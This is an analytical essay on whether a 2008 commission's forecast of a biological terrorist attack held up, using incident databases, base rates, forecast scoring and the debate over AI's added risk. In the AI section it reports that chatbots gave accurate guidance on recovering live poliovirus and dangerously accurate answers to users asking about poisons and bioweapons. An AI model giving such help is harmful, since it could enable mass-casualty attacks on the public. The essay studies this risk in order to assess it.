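The databases differ in their number of events mainly because they have different criteria for inclusion. The Maryland database includes planned violence and threats as well as attacks, so a plot that police broke up early counts as one event, as does a completed poisoning. It also counts toxins that are mainly biological. Of its 123 events, 51 involved ricin, 18 anthrax and 13 botulinum toxin. The agent is unknown in another 32, and a few involved sewage or HIV.

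Maryland also codes each event by the agent the perpetrator intended to use, regardless of which agent they obtained. In a chemical example from Tin and colleagues, someone who wanted hydrogen cyanide but obtained potassium cyanide is listed under hydrogen cyanide. By the same rule, someone who planned to use anthrax but obtained something harmless would be listed under anthrax. The 123 events are therefore better evidence of what perpetrators intended than of what they achieved.

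Some of the 19 deaths may also not have been caused by biological agents. An event that involved both chemical and biological agents counts under both headings. The deaths under all the headings add up to 984, but the total is 980, so four deaths seem to have been counted twice.

All these counts rest on incomplete public sources. *Regional Variation in Causes of Injuries among Terrorism Victims*, a study based on the Global Terrorism Database, warns that the database may miss attacks in countries that restrict the press, but says the shortfall is probably modest. Tin and colleagues give a similar warning about Maryland's data, in which the United States accounts for 118 of the 565 events of all four types. Part of that lead may reflect the number of American reporters. Governments also keep some foiled plots secret, and an attack can be mistaken for a natural outbreak, as Oregon's was for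 a year. These gaps make the number of attempts very uncertain. They matter less for mass-casualty attacks, because thousands of anthrax cases in a city would be very hard to overlook.

### How likely an attack looked from past rates

The commission could have started from a base rate, the number of such events per year in the past. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the rate of bioterrorism at about one incident a year, and cite other estimates of bioterrorism and biocrime that run from 0.35 to 3.5. If incidents arrive at a constant rate *r*, the chance of at least one in the forecast's 5.08 years is 1 − e^(−5.08*r*). This is 83 per cent even at the lowest estimate, and over 99 per cent at one incident a year. But many of these incidents are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. If they count, "more likely than not" greatly understated the probability, and Congress could have expected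 an incident without the forecast.

Two attacks on the scale of Oregon or the anthrax letters occurred in the 39 years from 1970 to the end of 2008. If only attacks of that scale count, this rate gives a chance of about 23 per cent of at least one over the forecast period. For the chance to reach one half, the danger had to be more than two and a half times its past average. That was possible, and the commission believed the danger was growing, but it did not compare the danger with its past average.

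There are no past cases of a larger attack to count, so any estimate has to be extrapolated. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism suggested that the number of attacks falls by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase in deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculate from this pattern that an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person. If there is one attack a year, as they assume, the chance of such a large attack over the forecast period is about 15 per cent. But this treats every recorded incident as fatal, when only one of Gryphon's 42 was. Correcting for that lowers the chance to about 0.4 per cent. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because one fatal incident is a weak basis for any rate and the pattern mixes chemical attacks with biological ones, but both are far below one half.

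The comparison would have been different if the commission's forecast had included chemical weapons, as McConnell's did. Non-state actors had used them more often than the other kinds of weapon, and with worse results. The Maryland database has 434 chemical events, with 965 deaths and 7,540 injuries.

### The record to December 2026

Biological incidents have remained few and small since the deadline. The Combating Terrorism Center article, drawing on a database last updated in 2017, noted only 11 small-scale incidents since 2012. In October 2026 Mauroni wrote that there had been no anthrax attack since 2001. Peter Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, concludes that terrorists since 9/11 have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. He expects artificial intelligence and synthetic biology to change this by letting terrorists create pathogens that earlier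 militants could not. Past incidents can't confirm or refute that prediction, because it concerns future capability.

The most serious recent allegation comes from India. On 5 May 2026 the National Investigation Agency, the country's counter-terrorism police, announced charges against a Hyderabad doctor and two other men over an alleged plot to poison people in public places with ricin. In a statement quoted in South First's *NIA files charges against three, including Hyderabad doctor, over bioterrorism conspiracy* (2026), the agency alleges that the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory, and that a handler linked to Islamic State had promised to make him the group's leader in South Asia. The other two allegedly moved money and weapons and scouted locations. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports that police had stopped the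 doctor at a toll plaza in November 2025 with illegal weapons and four litres of castor oil.

No court has yet tested these charges, and an early police account was less definite about the plot. *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (ThePrint, 2025) cites a source close to the investigation who said the doctor had not finished making the ricin. Police did not yet know how pure it was or how the men meant to use it, although two of them had scouted a Delhi market, an area of Ahmedabad and a political organisation's office in Lucknow. The agency took over the case in January 2026 and may have learned more since. If the allegations are true, the case is good evidence of intent in a group with foreign backing, but much weaker evidence that the group could have caused mass casualties.

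American cases from autumn 2026 are smaller or less clear. In Ohio, a federal grand jury indicted a 34-year-old man for possessing ricin (Phillips 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). He already had a conviction over a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley 2026, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*). That history suggests a political motive, but possession alone doesn't show what he meant to do with the toxin.

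In September the FBI began investigating a suspected ricin exposure at an apartment complex and a hospital in Michigan (CBS News, *FBI investigates suspected ricin exposure at Southwest Michigan apartment complex, hospital*). The exposure was only suspected, so it can't yet be counted as an attack or as terrorism. In November federal authorities charged an Oklahoma man with mailing hundreds of letters containing white powder to public officials. According to *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (MPR News, 2026), the powder was yeast or flour in the letters the FBI had fully tested. A database that includes threats could count those letters as bioterrorism, even though the tested powder was harmless.

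No mass-casualty biological attack by terrorists had come to light by early December 2026, 18 years after *World at Risk*.

### Scoring the forecast

A forecast that an event is "more likely than not" can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen, so it is more useful to compare its accuracy with that of a rival forecast. The commission's wording implies a probability above 50 per cent, so 50 per cent can stand for its lowest estimate. The rival here is a hypothetical sceptic who in December 2008 put the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 5 per cent.

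The commission gave a probability of 0.50 to there being no attack, and the sceptic gave it 0.95. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1, which is weak evidence. Someone who thought in 2008 that the commission was nine times as likely to be right as the sceptic should still have favoured the commission by nearly five to one in January 2014.

The longer record carries more weight. With a constant rate, a 50 per cent chance over 5.08 years works out at about 0.136 attacks a year, and a 5 per cent chance at about 0.010. Carry both rates forward to December 2026:

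- At the commission's rate, the chance of 18 years without an attack is e^(−0.136 × 18), or about 0.086.
- At the sceptic's rate, the chance is e^(−0.010 × 18), or about 0.83.

The ratio is now about 10 to 1 in the sceptic's favour, enough to bring the commission's nine-to-one supporter to roughly even odds.

The commission never made an 18-year forecast, however, and the constant rate is an assumption. The commission expected the spread of biotechnology to make attacks easier over time, which weakens the defense that the danger was particular to those five years, when al-Qaeda was stronger. If the rate had risen after 2013, such a long quiet period would be even more surprising.

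The ratio also depends on the sceptic's forecast. Against a sceptic who had said 20 per cent, the 18-year ratio is only about 5 to 1. A sceptic who had said 0.1 per cent would beat the one who said 5 per cent by just 1.2 to 1, although their forecasts differ fiftyfold. The 18-year record is therefore strong evidence against a risk as high as the commission's, but it doesn't show whether the true risk is closer to 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

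### The "unless" clause

The forecast applied only if the world did not take decisive action, and this comparison assumes that it did not. The report card supports that assumption up to January 2010. But the commission issued no grades for the remaining four years, and without an agreed standard for decisive action, the forecast cannot be clearly judged right or wrong.

Mauroni doubted that sound policy explained the lack of attacks. He acknowledged that the American campaign against al-Qaeda might have discouraged other groups from seeking such weapons, but thought it equally possible that they had never been very interested or capable.

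Evidence could in principle decide between these explanations. The clearest would be a plot that failed because of something governments did after December 2008, even though its members already had a virulent strain, the skill to grow it and a workable means of spreading it. Captured documents or testimony might also show that a group abandoned a biological project because new laboratory controls kept it from getting a strain. If tighter laboratory security prevented attacks, countries where security stayed lax should have had more of them, yet no country had the predicted attack.

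Vaccine stocks would not be evidence of this kind, because the forecast was about whether an attack would happen. Stocks can save lives after an attack, but they prevent one only if they discourage terrorists from trying.

If the charges hold up, the Indian case suggests what proof of a prevented attack might look like, with suspects, equipment and an unfinished product. But it came 12 years after the deadline and involved a toxin that does not spread from person to person. According to ThePrint, police made the first arrest after a confidential tip-off, so ordinary detective work may deserve more credit than any biodefence programme.

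## What the absence of attacks shows about intent

The absence of a mass-casualty biological attack for 18 years could mean that hardly anyone wants to carry one out, or that people have tried and failed.

The number of attacks per year equals the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. An attempt counts as serious here if someone has tried to obtain or make an agent in order to harm many people. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses the same two factors for catastrophic terrorism in general, and multiplies them by severity to get the expected harm. The table compares two imaginary worlds using illustrative numbers.

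| | Frequent attempts, nearly all failures | Rare attempts, all successful |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 100% |
| Attacks per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of 18 years without an attack | 84% | 84% |
| Expected attempts in 18 years | 9 | 0.18 |

A world with an attempt every other year and a 2 per cent success rate averages one attack a century, as does a world with one attempt a century that always succeeds. Eighteen years without an attack are therefore not evidence for one over the other. If better tools raised the success rate from 2 to 20 per cent, the first world would average one attack a decade. In the second, better tools would increase the number of attacks only if they also led more people to try.

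An absence of attacks could mean that few groups want to use biological weapons, or that many try and fail. Failed attempts would be more common in the second case, so attempts are much better evidence of intent than attacks. The Graham–Talent Commission therefore needed a count of recent attempts to support its claim that motivation was "clearly present".

### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Two organisations clearly intended to kill with biological weapons and failed. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world-ending war was near, and the cult came to see mass killing as part of its mission. It had money, scientists and thousands of followers. It worked on biological weapons for several years in the early 1990s and released agents more than once, but investigators have never traced a death to them. The cult did much more harm with sarin, a nerve agent. Its 1995 sarin attack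 on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

Al-Qaeda wanted a weapon to use against the United States and its allies. It began an anthrax programme in Afghanistan around 1999, with money, Taliban protection and a small laboratory. It had trouble keeping the specialists it hired, and the American-led invasion in late 2001 ended the work. No finished weapon has been found.

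If these were the only serious attempts by organisations since 1990, the rate was about one every 18 years, between the rates in the two imaginary worlds. The alleged ricin plot in India could be a third attempt. Two failures are weak evidence about the chance of success, because even if each attempt had a 50% chance of working, both would fail a quarter of the time.

### The Livermore workshop

In March 2026 the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in California, held a two-day biosecurity workshop with participants from government, the armed forces, universities and industry. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises what they said.

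The participants agreed that the bioterrorism threat had generally been low for 30 years, with exceptions such as the 2001 letters. They thought some larger, well-funded terrorist groups could probably make a biological weapon, or learn to, if they were motivated, but that almost no terrorist organisation intended to use one. A group with political goals needs the public to notice its attack and know who was responsible. A bombing is obvious at once, whereas an outbreak may look natural and leave its origin in doubt.

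The exception was apocalyptic groups, which may want mass death for its own sake. The participants thought these groups were few, and too small to have the resources for a biological weapon. One participant said only a few had ever tried and only the Oregon cult had succeeded.

Neither of the best-known cases fits this account well. Aum was large and rich, so a lack of resources can't explain its failure. The Oregon cult had a political aim and wanted to keep its attack secret. Publicity matters to most terrorists, but a group that wants a practical result may prefer to stay hidden.

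Buchanan and colleagues were much less sure of the reasons, writing in their key takeaways that the near total absence of biological attacks by armies or terrorists "has no good explanation". Technical barriers seemed low and deterrence weak. They suggested that explosives or chemicals might look more promising to attackers, or that the taboo against biological weapons might be stronger than people often presume. They also wondered whether adversaries' intentions were, in intelligence terms, secrets (facts that somebody knows and hides) or mysteries (things that nobody can yet know).

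Part of the contradiction disappears because the takeaway also covers states, and the workshop's panel on states could not agree why they had held back. The disagreement over difficulty remains, since the takeaway calls the technical barriers low, while the terrorism panel thought a usable weapon would probably stay beyond individuals and small apocalyptic groups. The document summarises a discussion, not a study. It gives no count of attempts and does not record how many participants held each view, so it is better evidence of what specialists believe than of what terrorists want.

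### Five explanations for the rarity of attacks

The simplest explanation is that few organisations want biological weapons, and the behaviour of strong groups supports this. Islamic State reportedly had the necessary tools and know-how but did not carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. This suggests that it had other priorities, though if the reports were wrong, it may have been unable to carry one out.

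Some groups have certainly wanted biological weapons and failed, as Aum and al-Qaeda did. The many small ricin plots also fit this explanation for the absence of attacks. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, toxins attract extremists for their psychological effect but are hard to purify and spread effectively. Many people who attempt bioterrorism may therefore never come close to a weapon that could kill hundreds.

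The evidence that prevention works is mixed. The invasion of Afghanistan ended al-Qaeda's programme, but it was a response to the attacks of 11 September, not to the anthrax work. Japanese police did not know about Aum's biological releases, so they did nothing to stop them. The threat of retaliation should deter governments, which have territory to lose, more than it deters a cult that expects the world to end.

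A preference for other weapons probably explains more of the absence of attacks than prevention does, at least for political groups. It also helps explain why few of them want biological weapons, so it supports the first explanation. Terrorists already have guns, vehicles and explosives that work, and they can use AI to help with these familiar methods too. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a New York Times account in which members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in a successful attack. This explanation is weakest where it claims that biological attacks attract too little attention, since the 2001 letters dominated the news for weeks.

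Some attempts have certainly gone unseen. The Japanese authorities learned of Aum's anthrax release only about two years later, after the subway attack. A failure that makes nobody ill leaves little to investigate, so the number of known attempts is a minimum. Hidden failures would mean that more people had tried, and a larger share had failed, than the record shows. The real world would then be closer to the hypothetical one with frequent attempts, where better tools do the most damage.

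### Insiders and lone actors

The argument about publicity applies to organisations with a cause to promote. A person acting from a grudge or a delusion may not care who gets the credit. About 17 per cent of the bioterrorism incidents in the Maryland database, as of 2017, involved such personal or idiosyncratic motives. The Livermore participants also thought that small, targeted crimes with biological agents were somewhat common, and called ricin a popular murder weapon. Such crimes show that someone is willing to kill, but not that they want to kill thousands, and the participants treated them as categorically different from mass-casualty terrorism.

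Microbiologists who work with dangerous pathogens provide a cleaner test of intent because they already have the skill and the access. Thousands have done this work for decades, and the scientist the Justice Department blamed for the 2001 letters is the only one known to have used that position for a deadly attack of this kind. This is strong evidence that very few capable people want to attack.

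The same evidence can support a more worrying conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people had the necessary skill and access throughout the past 50 years and one of them attacked, a rate of one attack per 500,000 person-years. If another million people gained the same skill and access and were just as peaceful, they would carry out an average of two attacks a year on the scale of the letters. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, and no tool has yet given a million people that ability. But someone can believe that intent is extremely rare and still worry about who gains capability.

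### Whether AI changes the risk

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that most individual attackers are disturbed, and that the unskilled ones might gain most from AI. He said he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they became widely possible. But he thought that small chances, "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", amounted to a serious risk of a major attack.

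Both sides of the dispute therefore accept that few people want to cause mass death with a disease. Amodei worries that, because hardly anyone has been both willing and able until now, helping even a few willing people could matter. The Livermore participants expected the willing and the able to remain separate groups. Capable organisations would still prefer other weapons, they thought, and apocalyptic groups would still lack many of the skills needed to store, transport and deliver an agent. They thought AI could help with parts of the work but could not replace those skills.

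Rare intent limits the risk less than it may seem to. At the rough rate of one serious attempt by an organisation every 18 years, a success rate of one in 100 would mean a successful attack every 1,800 years on average. If one in ten succeeded, there would be an attack every 180 years, and if all did, every 18 years. An attack every 18 years would be a terrible record, even with so few attempts. The sceptics' case therefore depends on failure remaining common as well as on intent remaining rare.

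The number of attempts can also change. Leitenberg feared that official warnings would attract terrorists to biological weapons. Similarly, more people may try to produce them if AI makes it seem easy, whether or not its help is any good. Kempkey and colleagues judged that AI-assisted planning would probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate of terrorist attacks. They stressed that they were judging the direction of the change, not its size.

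Past rates may also mislead for a more general reason, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Dark Speculation*. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. People have already imagined mass-casualty bioterrorism many times, so the subject most needs the underwriters' estimates.

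The best evidence on what AI adds comes from experiments. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed them in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and found that AI helped more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks modelled on parts of building a virus, although novices with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

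In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments place too much weight on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also held long dialogues with three AI models from 2024 and report that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that AI can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

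The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined person can teach himself difficult technical work. But the Norwegian made an explosive, which is a different task from growing a pathogen, and his choice of weapon fits the view that violent people prefer bombs. The dialogues show that the instructions were accurate but don't show that a beginner could follow them. The 153-person trial tested that more directly, and its result supports the sceptics. However, the failure of most novices at a few tasks does not rule out success by an unusually persistent person with months to spend.

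Amodei pointed to the unskilled as the people who gain most from AI help, whereas Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They expect lone actors to remain limited by practical skill, and organised groups to do more with the same information by pooling people and equipment. If they are right, the most worrying recipient of AI help is a small group with partial training, and nobody knows how many such groups have any wish to attack.

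Safety tests provide little evidence of how many people would attempt an attack, because the volunteers in them try at the researchers' request. The results bear on whether an attempt would succeed. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) found that AI developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposed describing attackers by six attributes, which include prior knowledge, money and time but not motive.

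Anthropic acknowledged much of this uncertainty in a risk report from early 2026, writing that it did not know how skilled real attackers would be and that experts disagreed about tacit knowledge. In a company trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using its Claude Opus 4 model without safeguards scored 63 per cent, against 25 per cent for those with only the internet, but all of them hit critical failures. Anthropic judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk to be "very low but not negligible". It still prioritised biological threats because a pandemic could do so much damage that the expected harm would be substantial even with few attempts.

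Most experts consider a major biological catastrophe unlikely, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which carried New York Times reporting. But dozens said that AI was among several advances that had meaningfully raised the risk by enabling more people to cause harm.

### What AI companies have seen

Unlike earlier researchers, AI companies can observe people asking for help. Pearl relayed a Wall Street Journal report that in the summer of 2025 hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It said it refers cases to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

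Some of the users who made these hundreds of requests may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the safeguards, and those asking about poisons may have had a single victim in mind. Still, the figure suggests that many more people are willing to ask than have ever been caught attempting an attack. To estimate intent from it, a researcher would need to know how many of the users went on to seek materials.

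Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used the company's models for research that could support biological weapons development. Three cases involved dangerous viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. Several had links to state institutions or programmes. The company did not assert that the scientists intended harm, and said the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats. It also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

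The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* called the cases "potential plots", a stronger claim than the company made. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that the situation was "incredibly nuanced" and that users do not announce a plan to kill everybody. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, so even a complete transcript may leave the user's motive unclear.

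None of the five cases involved a known terrorist group, so they don't add to the count of terrorist attempts. They are, however, evidence about what the newer models can do. Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. The trials that found little benefit in laboratory work used models from that earlier period.
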